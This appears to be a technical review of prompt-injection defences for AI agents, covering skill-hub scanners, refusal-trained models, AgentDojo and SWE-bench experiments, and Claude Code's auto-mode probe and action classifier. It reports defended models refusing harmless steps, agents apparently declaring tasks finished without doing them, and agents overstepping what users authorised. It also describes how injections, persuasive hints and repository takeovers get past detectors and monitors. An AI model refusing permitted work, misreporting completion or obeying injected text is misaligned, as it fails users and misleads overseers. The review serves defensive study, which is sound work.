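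Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. They labelled the skills from public hubs by judging intent and harm separately. They called a skill malicious if its author meant to compromise the user and suspicious if the intent was unclear. If the intent was legitimate, they called the skill risky if it could still do damage and benign if they found no harmful behaviour. Of 157 skills that an earlier dataset had labelled malicious, they kept that label for 95 and relabelled 34 as benign, so the research data itself contained false alarms.

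The researchers left the suspicious and risky skills out of the test. A hub has to judge those too, so its scanners would probably raise more false alarms than the table shows. Most of the benign skills (538 of 591) came from other datasets, and the researchers kept the labels from those datasets. The ranges cover three language models.

| Scanner | Benign skills blocked | Malicious skills blocked |
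|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod, rules only | 0% | 7.4% |
| skillscan-security, rules only | 50.4% | 85.1% |
| skill-scanner, rules only | 12.0% | 36.1% |
| skill-scanner with a language model | 16.6–17.8% | 88.1–95.1% |
| skillspector, rules only | 17.3% | 52.0% |
| skillspector with a language model | 7.0–22.2% | 68.7–94.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, language-model agent | 7.3–13.6% | 79.8–87.5% |
| skill-vetter, language-model agent | 6.3–30.8% | 92.4–94.6% |

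Part of the difference comes from what the language model is allowed to do. In skill-scanner, it can add findings but cannot remove those produced by the rules, so using it can only increase false alarms. In skillspector, a second pass reviews all the findings and can discard them, and the false-positive rate fell with two of the three models. The choice of model also matters. With the same written procedure, skill-vetter blocked 6.3% of benign skills using Qwen3.6 and 30.8% using GPT-5.4, while the detection rate with GPT-5.4 was less than two percentage points higher.

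Some verdicts also change between runs. Over three runs with Qwen3.6, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of the skills from that earlier dataset, and skillspector on 57.4%. Resubmitting a blocked skill might therefore get it through, whether the skill is harmless or malicious.

Requiring several scanners to agree would remove many false alarms, but also most detections. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and all three flagged just 0.69% of the skills. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal checks files for known malware, while skillspector judges what the instructions ask for. Skillspector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that the hub had classed as malicious. The hub's verdicts are themselves automated, so the comparison measures disagreement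 and cannot show which scanner was right.

### What the scanners took for attacks

Yang and colleagues traced the false alarms to 2,790 findings, taking up to three from each wrongly blocked skill. These were the largest causes:

| Cause | Share of findings |
|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local files and settings | 36% |
| Code that an attacker might be able to exploit | 19% |
| Mismatch between the skill's description and its behaviour | 12% |
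| Instruction-like text | 10% |
| Installing software or running remote code | 9% |

Nearly half of the credential findings concerned normal use of a service. A scanner blocked one skill, which makes telephone calls for the user, because it sent its access key to the calling service that had issued the key. Such keys are common in harmless skills. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 research skills, 29 of which refer to a setting that looks like a credential. To tell authentication from theft, a scanner has to determine whose key it is and where the skill sends it.

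Of the findings about instruction-like text, 45% concerned instructions that served the skill's own task. One example told the agent not to ask permission before starting the third phase of a process, which a scanner flagged as an attempt to bypass the user's control. Words such as "system" or "policy" triggered another 40%, and NotInject exposes the same reliance on particular words. The remaining 15% involved skills that might let outside text influence the agent, for example by having it follow comments on a pull request. This is a weakness, but it does not make the skill malicious.

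These shares depend on which scanners were in the test, and a scanner that raises many false alarms contributes more findings. Even so, attack-like wording was a fairly small part of the problem. Most findings were about things that useful software does, such as logging in, running commands and installing packages.

### Giving the scanner more context

Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions based on these causes. The new version tells the model that authentication needed for the task is not theft, and that a command or an incomplete description does not justify rejecting a skill without evidence of an attack. It also tells the model not to dismiss an attack because it is written in prose or takes effect later.

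On 150 new benign skills from one of the original benchmarks, average false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from 66.3 to 8.7, and missed attacks fell from 10.7 to 6.3 out of 150. On a second benchmark, not used in the analysis, false alarms with the same model fell from 7.7 to 1.7 out of 112, and missed attacks fell from 52.3 to 32.3 out of 154. With Qwen3.6, however, the rewritten version missed slightly more attacks on this second benchmark. The researchers did not test attackers who had read the new instructions and could present a theft as routine authentication.

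In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined 2,887 cases in which two scanners had both flagged a skill. They had a language model compare each skill with its repository's documentation and code, and only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. Two reviewers independently checked 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign.

That makes a high false-alarm rate likely, but 0.52% probably underestimates the share of skills that were malicious. The 15 were cases where the repository itself looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in an otherwise respectable project could have been missed. The model also received only excerpts, with at most three code files of 100 lines each.

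An attacker can also inherit a repository's good reputation. Some hubs list skills by their GitHub address and fetch them from there. If the owner has renamed the account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put new content at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories open to this takeover, with 121 listed skills depending on them, and reserved the account names to keep attackers out.

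## Models trained to refuse injected instructions: failed steps, retries and timeouts

Some developers fine-tune the agent's own model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, instead of screening text with a detector. The agent then always receives the page, but the model can learn the same over-defence from its training examples. If it does, the agent fails to act because the model declines a harmless step or produces output that the surrounding software cannot run.

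*StruQ* (2024) puts the trusted prompt and the untrusted data in separate marked fields and trains the model to follow only the prompt. *SecAlign* (2024) gives the model an injected input with two possible answers and trains it to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection. Both methods are meant to make the model ignore injections and continue the user's task rather than refuse.

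### Position, trigger words and topic

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to two small open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, and tested the models on inputs without attacks. They looked for three shortcuts, based on a text's position, trigger words and topic.

To test position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for both answers. They counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer. These are the results on MMLU:

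| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama results are hard to interpret because the prompt put the second question in the field for untrusted data. Although the system instruction was to answer both questions, these defences train a model to ignore tasks in that field. The Mistral prompts had no such field, so their results are better evidence of a shortcut. In another test with five questions per prompt, the original Mistral answered at least 98% of the questions at every position. The StruQ version answered all of the first questions, 61% of the second and 55% of the fifth. Since most of the drop comes at the second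 question, the model seems to have learned to do one task and stop.

The evidence on trigger words is weaker. The researchers asked each model whether the 113 NotInject sentences with three trigger words were injections. Llama with SecAlign wrongly flagged 15.9% of them, compared with 7.1% for the undefended model. Mistral's rate rose from 2.7% to 15.0% with StruQ and fell to zero with SecAlign. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 50% from a single trigger token, comes from a test of Lakera Guard, a separate detector, in which every sentence had three trigger words. A model that misclassifies a sentence might still follow it correctly during a task.

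The paper reports that accuracy on unfamiliar topics falls by up to 40%, but its test never compares familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the results don't tie the loss to topic. Five of the six average accuracies it lists also equal the averages from the two-question test, so they apparently count the refused second questions again. The defended models still did worse on the first questions alone. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 60% with StruQ and to 55% with SecAlign, and Mistral's fell from 45.5% to about 30% with either defense.

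### Refusal, retry and the same refusal

An agent has to produce a usable action at every step, so a habit of refusing could do more damage to an agent's work than to a single answer. Li and Zhao, two of the same researchers, tested this in *The Autonomy Tax* (March 2026). They ran defended and undefended models on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with a limit of ten steps per task. The tasks contained no attacks, but each tool output had a 30% chance of carrying an added phrase that resembled one.

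If the model refuses or writes a malformed action, the agent software treats this as a recoverable error, adds a message such as "Previous attempt failed. Try alternative approach" and calls the model again. In one example, the user asks for the quarterly report in a documents folder. The undefended Llama lists the files and gives the answer in two steps. The SecAlign version replies that it cannot interact with file systems, although the prompt lists its file tools, and repeats this until the tenth step.

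Retrying works when errors are random. If Llama with SecAlign had refused at each step independently, with the same 47% probability as at the first step, it would have refused ten times in a row on fewer than one task in a thousand. But it reached the step limit on 36% of tasks, 23 percentage points more than the undefended version. Li and Zhao had the models always choose the most probable next word, so only the error message and the growing history could make a retry differ from the last attempt. Some randomness in word choice might have rescued a few tasks.

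| Model | Failed at step 1 | Listed as completed | Reached the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 3.1% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 with Meta-SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

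The paper compares Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, with Llama 3, although Meta-SecAlign was built on Llama 3.1. The abstract also compares different models when it contrasts timeouts on 99% of tasks, for Mistral with SecAlign, with 13% for undefended Llama. Undefended Mistral already ran out of steps on half the tasks, so SecAlign roughly doubled its timeouts.

### Failures before the agent had read anything

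At step 1 the agent has only its instructions and the user's request. No tool has run yet, so a failure there cannot be a false alarm about a tool output. With StruQ, about nine in ten of these failures were malformed actions rather than refusals. Li and Zhao checked that the failures did not come from their software mishandling StruQ's formatting tags. The models had lost some of their ability to use tools, which is a serious drawback of the training but a different problem from mistaking harmless text for an attack.

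Later failures are more ambiguous. Mistral with SecAlign began 52 of the 97 tasks with a valid action but finished only one task, so at least 51 failed after a valid first action. In one of them, the user asks for a transfer to savings if the bank balance is above $1,000. The model checks the balance, finds $1,247.50, and then declines nine times to proceed with financial transactions. That looks like a false alarm set off by a harmless record. It is unknown how many of the 51 failures were similar, because the undefended model often got stuck too and the paper reports no run without the added phrases.

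The way Li and Zhao trained SecAlign may also have encouraged refusals. In their example training item, the user asks for a file's contents, and the file contains an order to delete everything. The preferred answer is to refuse to execute instructions from the file. Under SecAlign's published method, the preferred answer would be the file's contents. If the rest of their 30,000 training items resemble this one, the experiment shows the effect of rewarding refusals, and its numbers may not apply to SecAlign as originally designed.

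### What counted as a completed task

With StruQ, Llama failed the first step of 75 tasks (77%) but still completed 80% of tasks, partly because retries often worked. It reached the limit on only 19 tasks, so at least 56 of the 75 recovered.

The scoring probably explains the rest. The paper defines a completed task as one that ends with a correct result, but completions and timeouts add up to 100% for every model. No task is recorded as finished with a wrong answer, though small models often give wrong answers. Apparently any task that the agent declared finished counted as complete. The step counts also suggest this. Llama with StruQ finished 40 tasks within two steps but started only 22 with a valid action, so it seems to have declared at least 18 tasks done without running any tool.

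This matters most for Meta-SecAlign, whose loss of one percentage point is the study's most encouraging result. An agent that finishes tasks as often as before may still get more of them wrong. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports that the same 8-billion-parameter model solved 25% of AgentDojo's banking tasks.

### Harmless documentation

Li and Zhao also gave the models 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". The defended models refused between 25% and 71% of them. Llama with StruQ refused a note on ignoring whitespace differences in git diff and one on overriding a default timeout. Llama with SecAlign refused only 1 of the 30 general notes but 14 of the 31 on security topics, such as bypassing certificate validation in a development environment.

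These are clear false alarms, and the texts are typical of what a coding agent reads. But Li and Zhao selected the 61 texts from a larger pool because an undefended model had completed them and a defended one had refused, so the percentages do not estimate how often a defended model would refuse ordinary documentation. For many of the study's attack samples, they similarly looked for attacks that an undefended model resisted and a defended one did not, so the finding that defence training lowers security needs the same caution.

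The results also list refusal rates of 0.6% for undefended Llama 3.1 and 0.2% for Meta-SecAlign. These cannot come from the 61 texts, because a single refusal would be 1.6%. They match a separate run on 500 harmless prompts, in which Llama 3.1 refused three and Meta-SecAlign refused one. The paper therefore gives no rate for Meta-SecAlign on the 61 texts. StruQ's 54.5% on Mistral does not match a whole number of refusals out of 61 either, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

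### The same damage at 70 billion parameters, and a repair

Li and Zhao tested only now-old models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The developers of the defences have since tested larger ones. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) has the same first author as StruQ and SecAlign. Its revised version cites neither of the two critical studies, but it reports even worse damage. Applying the original SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B cut the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed from 59.8% to 6.2%.

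They traced part of the loss to SecAlign's training, which always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after several instructions in the system message. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the model treated the user's request as the injection and returned an empty answer.

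Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the training injections at the start of the data. It also replaces the example answers, which came from an outdated model, with answers the model itself wrote before the training. The model completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks with only one of these changes and 84.5% with both, well above the undefended model. The developers found that the undefended Llama often produced no usable tool call or got stuck in loops, but they could not explain why the training fixed this. Three other models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 4 Scout, each lost one or two of the 97 tasks.

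The repaired model can also work with text that looks like an instruction, rather than simply avoiding it. When the developers asked it to paraphrase commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended Llama.

Meta-SecAlign gives little protection against a persistent attacker, however. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, trained models on stronger attacks and changed the training target to

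π_target(answer | injected input) = π_undefended(answer | the same input without the injection)

Here π is the probability that a model gives a particular answer. SecAlign's training kept the model close to the undefended model's behaviour on injected inputs, which is the behaviour the training was supposed to remove. The new target is what the undefended model would have done with clean data, so a refusal is rewarded only if that model would also have refused. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B. The second row comes from *AgentDyn* (2026), a set of 60 tasks in which the data should change what the agent does next.

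| | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn tasks completed | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded within 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

The completion rates differ by only a few tasks, so the loss in performance that Li and Zhao described has almost disappeared on these benchmarks. All three models had their reasoning mode switched off. In the AgentDojo tests, the software also repeated the user's request during the task, which could hide a tendency to lose track of it. *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on another competing defence, provides some evidence of this tendency. It tested Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model in 100 three-turn conversations and found that the model followed far fewer instructions after reading untrusted text. A developer who asks for a second change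 after the agent has read a web page could run into the same problem.

An agent using Meta-SecAlign can put all outside text in the untrusted field, so Li and Zhao overstate the problem when they object that malicious text must be identified in advance. Untrusted text that the model should follow remains difficult, however. *SecPO* explicitly excludes cases where the model should follow instructions in the data because they serve the user's request, and *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that training a model to discount tool outputs makes it less useful in exactly those cases. The install command in the invented migration guide is one such case. A developer could mark the guide as trusted, but the model would then also treat anything an attacker had added to it as trusted.

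## Task completion with the defence switched on: AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall and software-repair tests

Li and Zhao measured how defence training affected an agent by running whole tasks with and without it. Detectors need the same test, because false-positive and detection rates don't show whether an agent recovers when a false alarm removes a page, or whether it would have obeyed an attack that the detector caught.

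These tests measure the share of tasks completed and the share of attacks that succeed under each setting. In most comparisons between two settings, the agent completes more tasks under one and fewer attacks succeed under the other, so the operator has to choose. But if a setting is worse than another on both measures, the operator can rule it out without deciding how much harm a false alarm or a successful attack does.

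### The detector in the original AgentDojo tests

When Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in 2024, they also tested four defences on GPT-4o. They measured benign task completion on the 97 tasks without attacks. They measured completion under attack and attack success on 629 cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. Completion under attack is the share in which the agent does the user's task without harmful side effects, and attack success is the share in which it does what the attacker wanted. Code checks the final state of the simulated mailbox or bank account, so an injection cannot sway the scoring as it might sway a language-model judge.

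The detector was a ProtectAI classifier, apparently the v2 model, that read every tool output. If the detector flagged anything, the software aborted the run. Another defence repeated the user's request after each tool call. The tool filter had GPT-4o choose the tools it needed before reading any untrusted text, then removed the rest.

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
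|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 47.7% or 57.7% |
| Repeated request | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Tool filter | 56.3% | 7.5% |
| Detector | 21.1% | about 8% |

The first row has two figures for attack success because the paper's tables report different values. The fourth defence put markers around tool outputs and told the model not to follow any instructions between them. With this defence, the agent completed 55.6% of tasks under attack.

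The detector was negligibly worse than the tool filter at preventing attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with the detector. Part of that gap arose because any flag aborted the run, so a correct detection ended the user's task just as a false alarm did. Even with a perfect detector, the agent would therefore complete almost no tasks under attack, except those where it never reached the injection.

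Benign completion, the share of tasks completed without attacks, is the fairer measure of false alarms because every abort is then a mistake. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that the detector "has too many false positives" and considerably reduces benign completion. This fits Liu's replay, where ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69% of the same tasks. Several of the other defences raised benign completion, presumably by keeping the model focused on the request. Repeating the request raised GPT-4o's completion rate from 69.0% to 85.5%.

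The two better defences also have weaknesses. An attacker can counter the repeated request by also telling the model to ignore later instructions. The tool filter fails when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need, or when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of cases. Coding agents usually need a command line, and an attacker can do almost anything with one, so a tool filter would do little to protect the agent reading the altered migration guide.

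### LlamaFirewall on stored AgentDojo runs

Meta reduced false alarms by narrowing what its detector is designed to catch. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source safeguard system for agents, which Meta also uses in production. The original PromptGuard was designed to detect any text that might divert an agent from its goal. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect only explicit attempts to override a model's instructions.

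The system leaves subtler attacks to AlignmentCheck, a prompted model that receives the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and its latest action. It judges whether the action serves a goal other than the user's, and it is prompted to allow the action when in doubt. It does not read tool outputs, partly so that an injection cannot reach it directly. An alarming sentence on a page therefore cannot trigger a false alarm by itself. The agent would also have to act in a way that looks unrelated to the request. For example, a coding agent might respond to a failing test by editing a configuration file elsewhere in the repository.

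Chennabasappa and colleagues tested both parts on stored AgentDojo runs instead of a live agent. Ten models had each done the tasks once without attacks and once with injections. They passed the stored messages to the scanners in order. If a scanner flagged a successful attack-free run at any point, they counted the run as a failure. If it flagged a run in which an attack had succeeded, they counted the attack as prevented.

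These rules affect both numbers. A live agent might have recovered from some of the false alarms, although in Perplexity's live test nearly every blocked page led to a failed task. An attack also seems to have counted as prevented even if the detector flagged it only after the harmful action.

| Setting | Harmless tasks completed | Successful harmless runs lost | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
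| No safeguard | 47.7% | | 17.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 47.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 43.1% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| Both | 42.7% | 10.6% | 1.8% |

No setting in this table is worse than another on both attacks prevented and harmless tasks completed, but the number of harmless tasks lost for each further attack prevented rises sharply. If one task in 100 is attacked, Prompt Guard 2 would prevent about 10 attacks over 10,000 tasks and lose about 71 harmless tasks, or 7 for each attack prevented. Adding AlignmentCheck would prevent about 6 more attacks and lose about 430 more tasks, or 74 for each further attack. The average for the combination is about 31, which doesn't show this increase.

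These prices depend on how readily the models obey injections, and the stored runs contained only one style of attack.

AlignmentCheck's effect on task completion also depends on the model it runs on. The table shows results with Llama 4 Maverick. Two smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, blocked attacks but severely reduced task completion. One of the paper's examples suggests why. An injection makes a shopping agent list saved apartments, and all six models in the example flag the action. But the 1-billion-parameter model's output justifies the flag by citing the agent's search for product IDs, which was part of the user's request. A checker that flags actions on this basis would probably flag the harmless search too.

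Chennabasappa and colleagues also compared Prompt Guard 2 with other open detectors, setting each detector's threshold so that it reduced task completion by 3%. Prompt Guard 2 stopped the most attacks. Comparing detectors at an equal loss of tasks is more useful to an operator than comparing them at an equal false-positive rate, because the loss depends on how false alarms cluster within tasks. The researchers appear to have set the thresholds using the same runs they tested on.

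### Fixing bugs without reading the report

The tests above involved no programming. To test programming, researchers often use SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues. The agent receives an issue and a copy of the repository, and solves the task if its changes pass the tests for that issue. SWE-bench Lite is a selection of 300 of these tasks. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, so the issue text is untrusted, but the agent has to act on it.

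Privilege separation avoids having to classify untrusted text by giving it only to a quarantined agent that cannot act. A separate, privileged agent takes the actions without seeing the text. In the strictest version, the privileged agent cannot read anything the quarantined agent learns, so if it were asked to fix a bug described in the text, it would have to guess what the bug was.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) let the quarantined agent pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the designer wrote in advance. None of these can carry an attacker's own instruction. Jacob also led the earlier work on PromptShield.

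For a bug fix, the quarantined agent investigates the issue and fills in a form. It picks one of about fifty bug categories, estimates the size of the repair, and lists suspicious regions of code by file number and line number. A planning agent that sees only the form and the repository writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the issue returns the number of the best plan, and the privileged agent works from that plan and the form.

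The researchers tested the system with GPT-5.2 on 180 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, after leaving out feature requests and setting some repositories aside for development. The undefended agent solved 123 issues (68.3%), while the separated agent solved 81 (45.0%). The attack success rate fell from 98.9% for the undefended agent to zero for the separated one.

This system cannot raise a false alarm, because no part of it decides whether a text is an attack. It treats an issue that quotes an entire injection the same way as one about a spelling mistake. But every issue loses information before it reaches the privileged agent. Suppose a user reports that a date function crashes on empty input and should return nothing instead. The privileged agent is told only that lines 40 to 58 of a certain file contain an uncaught exception. It can find the crash, but it might replace the exception with a clearer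 error message and fail the tests. Jacob and colleagues likewise attribute the lost solutions to the importance of natural-language context in real issues.

Results from their other two agents support that explanation. A shopping agent received product reviews as scores from 0 to 10, and a scheduling agent received proposed meeting times as calendar slots. With the defence on, the shopping agent's success rate went from 21.8% to 22.4%, and the scheduling agent's went from 90% to 91%. The information these agents needed fits into numbers and fixed choices. An install command from a migration guide would fit only if the designer had already included it among the choices.

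An attacker can still mislead the quarantined agent into listing the wrong files. That wastes the privileged agent's effort but cannot give it a new task.

### Short hints, a detector and a warning

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recovers most of the lost information by letting through small amounts of free text. An Explore Agent reads the issue and follows what the acting agent, called the Safe Agent, has done so far. At each step, it can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters. The researchers argue that attacks on the strongest models usually need long texts, while the next step of a repair needs only a little information.

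A prompted detector screens each hint and blocks it if it looks like an injection. The Safe Agent's prompt also contains a warning to treat hints as background information and never as commands. The table gives results for GPT-5.2 on 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench Lite.

| What the acting agent receives | Issues solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The full issue | 61.2% | 97.0% |
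| Nothing from the issue | 0% | 0% |
| Screened hints | 62.5% | 0% |

Passing on the full issue stopped fewer attacks than passing on hints, and the agent also solved fewer issues, though only by three. Passing on nothing stopped as many attacks as passing on hints but made the agent useless.

The detector in AgentDojo ended whole tasks, while the one here did not measurably reduce task completion. Where each detector sits in its system probably explains much of the difference. A false alarm on a hint removes at most 100 characters, and the Explore Agent can send a different hint at the next step, whereas a blocked web page stays blocked. These results are for the whole system, so they do not show how many harmless hints the detector blocked. In a separate test on a subset of the tasks, the detector and the warning each made the Safe Agent more secure, and the two worked best together.

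The hints lack the guarantee that typed data provide. Hu and colleagues used a program to write persuasive malicious hints and planted them in the issues, with instructions to copy them. Malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those 57. It did not carry out the attack again when each of the 11 tasks was rerun five times. The system costs about twice as much per issue as the undefended agent.

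With hints of up to 200 characters and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, the agent completed 61 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 60 without the defence. It completed only 14 of the 21 Slack tasks, down from 19. Many of these involve reading web pages and messages and relaying their contents, and short hints may leave out too much. Gains in the other three groups made up for the loss. CaMeL, a system that plans its actions before it reads untrusted text, completed 30.9% of the tasks and stopped every attack. However, Hu and colleagues had reduced the number of times it could retry, and they give its originally reported completion rate as about 35%.

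In the SWE-bench test, only the issue was untrusted, and the Safe Agent could read the repository and the output of its commands directly. The Slack result suggests that the agent might complete fewer coding tasks if it also had to learn about a library from web pages through hints.

### Harmless counterparts to malicious requests

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often safeguards make a coding agent refuse legitimate work. It pairs each of ten malicious requests with a harmless one that also arrives through a failing test and usually asks for a similar operation. The harmless requests include installing a required package, deleting stale cache files and adding the key that a project's build server uses to deploy code. The researchers tested each request 15 times on each of two models, and locked the surrounding files so that the agent could not make the test pass by editing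 them.

The safeguards were instructions in the agent's system prompt, not detectors. They were a generic warning that tool outputs and test failures might contain unsafe instructions, and an explicit policy banning six kinds of action, including reading secrets, changing permissions and deleting logs.

| Model and safeguard | Harmless requests completed | Malicious requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
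| Claude Sonnet 4.5, generic warning | 100% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, explicit policy | 60.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, generic warning | 88.7% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, explicit policy | 20.7% | 11.3% |

The generic warning had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the policy stopped most attacks but also much of the legitimate work. The comparison includes no runs without a safeguard, so it is unclear how many harmless requests GPT-5.4-mini would have completed without one. With the warning, 15 of its 17 failures were on the package installation request, which it never completed.

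The averages combine very different results for individual operations. Under the policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 installed the package every time but never added the deployment key or registered a health check through the project's own interface. For two of the ten pairs, GPT-5.4-mini obeyed the malicious request more often than the harmless one. It carried out 53% of the malicious deletions and none of the harmless ones, and 60% of the malicious permission changes compared with 13% of the harmless ones. Under the generic warning, the model had carried out every malicious request in these two pairs, so the policy still reduced attacks, but it did not help the model distinguish malicious requests from harmless ones.

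One pair had perfect results with both models. The harmless request was to rebuild a cache once, and the malicious version demanded the same rebuild many times. The policy banned fixed numbers of retries, so it could block the malicious version without banning the rebuild. In most of the other pairs, the two requests involved similar operations but differed in purpose or target. A rule that names only the operation has to allow both or block both. Similarly, a detector that receives only the text of a hidden GitHub comment has to treat it the same way whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote it.

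Some of the refusals may have been reasonable. Many developers would want an agent to ask before adding a login key on instructions in a failing test's output, even if the key turns out to be correct. The 60.7% therefore includes both clear false alarms and caution that some operators would choose.

### Solved tasks with web access

No published experiment appears to have tested released detectors, such as Prompt Guard 2 or PIGuard, on a coding agent with web access and counted the tasks it solves. AgentDojo includes web pages but no programming, and the SWE-bench tests above did not measure how well the agent copes with losing a page of documentation.

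*AgentGuard* (2026) tests guardrails on Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent. The guardrails are learned from sessions in which an agent behaved abnormally. Across 100 tasks, they cut the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0% to 26.7%. Benign task completion also fell, from 49.0% to 42.0%, and the guarded agent refused work it should have done in 58 of 300 runs, while the unguarded agent never did. "Successful task completion", a separate measure that apparently requires the agent to handle adversarial steps correctly as well as finish the work, rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. If most real sessions contain no adversarial step, the fall in benign completion is the better guide to what developers would notice.

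The number of write operations a task requires can also matter more than the guard's accuracy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls against formal rules. In a read-only deployment, success on benign tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% overall because the rules also blocked legitimate writes. Success stayed at about 75% on telecom tasks, which rarely require writes. A coding agent could hardly work under such a rule, since it has to edit files to fix anything.

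An experiment with released detectors would need many tasks, because the better detectors cause few failures. Prompt Guard 2 lowered completion on the stored AgentDojo runs by 0.7 percentage points. On a benchmark of 232 issues, that would be a loss of one or two issues, smaller than the three-issue difference between the Twin Agent system and its undefended counterpart. The loss could be larger in coding sessions, which have more tool outputs than AgentDojo tasks, but a team would need repeated runs to distinguish it from ordinary variation in how many issues an agent solves.

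## Warn, re-check and continue: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code has the web access that the software-repair tests lacked, and Anthropic has published the design of its safeguards and some error rates. In auto mode, a detector screens what the agent reads. When it flags something, it adds a warning without removing any content, and the agent continues. A separate classifier reviews risky actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent is told and can try something else.

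Anthropic built auto mode because asking users for approval had become a weak safeguard. Claude Code used to request approval before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode is meant mainly for users who turned the requests off altogether and let the agent run anything.

### The probe and the action classifier

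Anthropic calls the detector a probe. The word usually means a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, but Anthropic does not explain how this one works. The probe scans files, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools before they enter the agent's context. If a text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the agent gets a warning to treat the text as suspect and return to the user's request.

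The action classifier is a prompted language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool outputs or the agent's explanations. Text injected into a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. When Anthropic included the tool outputs and explanations, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

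The agent can read and search files and edit code inside the project without review, but the classifier checks most shell commands and changes elsewhere on the machine. The classifier's prompt lists actions to block, such as mass deletion, and exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares.

In the migration-guide example, the probe might flag "Ignore the earlier steps", but the agent would still receive the page, including the install command. When the agent tried to run that command, the classifier would get the developer's request to fix the build and the command, including the package name. It could not check whether the name came from the maintainers or an attacker, because it never receives the guide. If version 5 needed a package that the project had not declared, the classifier would have to decide whether "fix the build" covers installing it, and might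 block a harmless command. Anthropic accepts this loss of information in return for resistance to injection.

### Two stages and their error rates

Anthropic has published error rates only for the action classifier. It gives none for the probe in the original description or in the later announcement and documentation, so outsiders can't tell how often harmless pages get a warning.

A 2026 paper on other probes, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, points out that the harmless examples in the standard evaluation come from other moments in attacked sessions and differ from the injected examples in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read. A probe trained on such examples could learn timing and length, then raise false alarms on harmless text that arrives at a similar point.

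The action classifier works in two stages. First, the model gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If the answer is to allow the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. The model therefore reasons only about actions that the fast first stage flagged.

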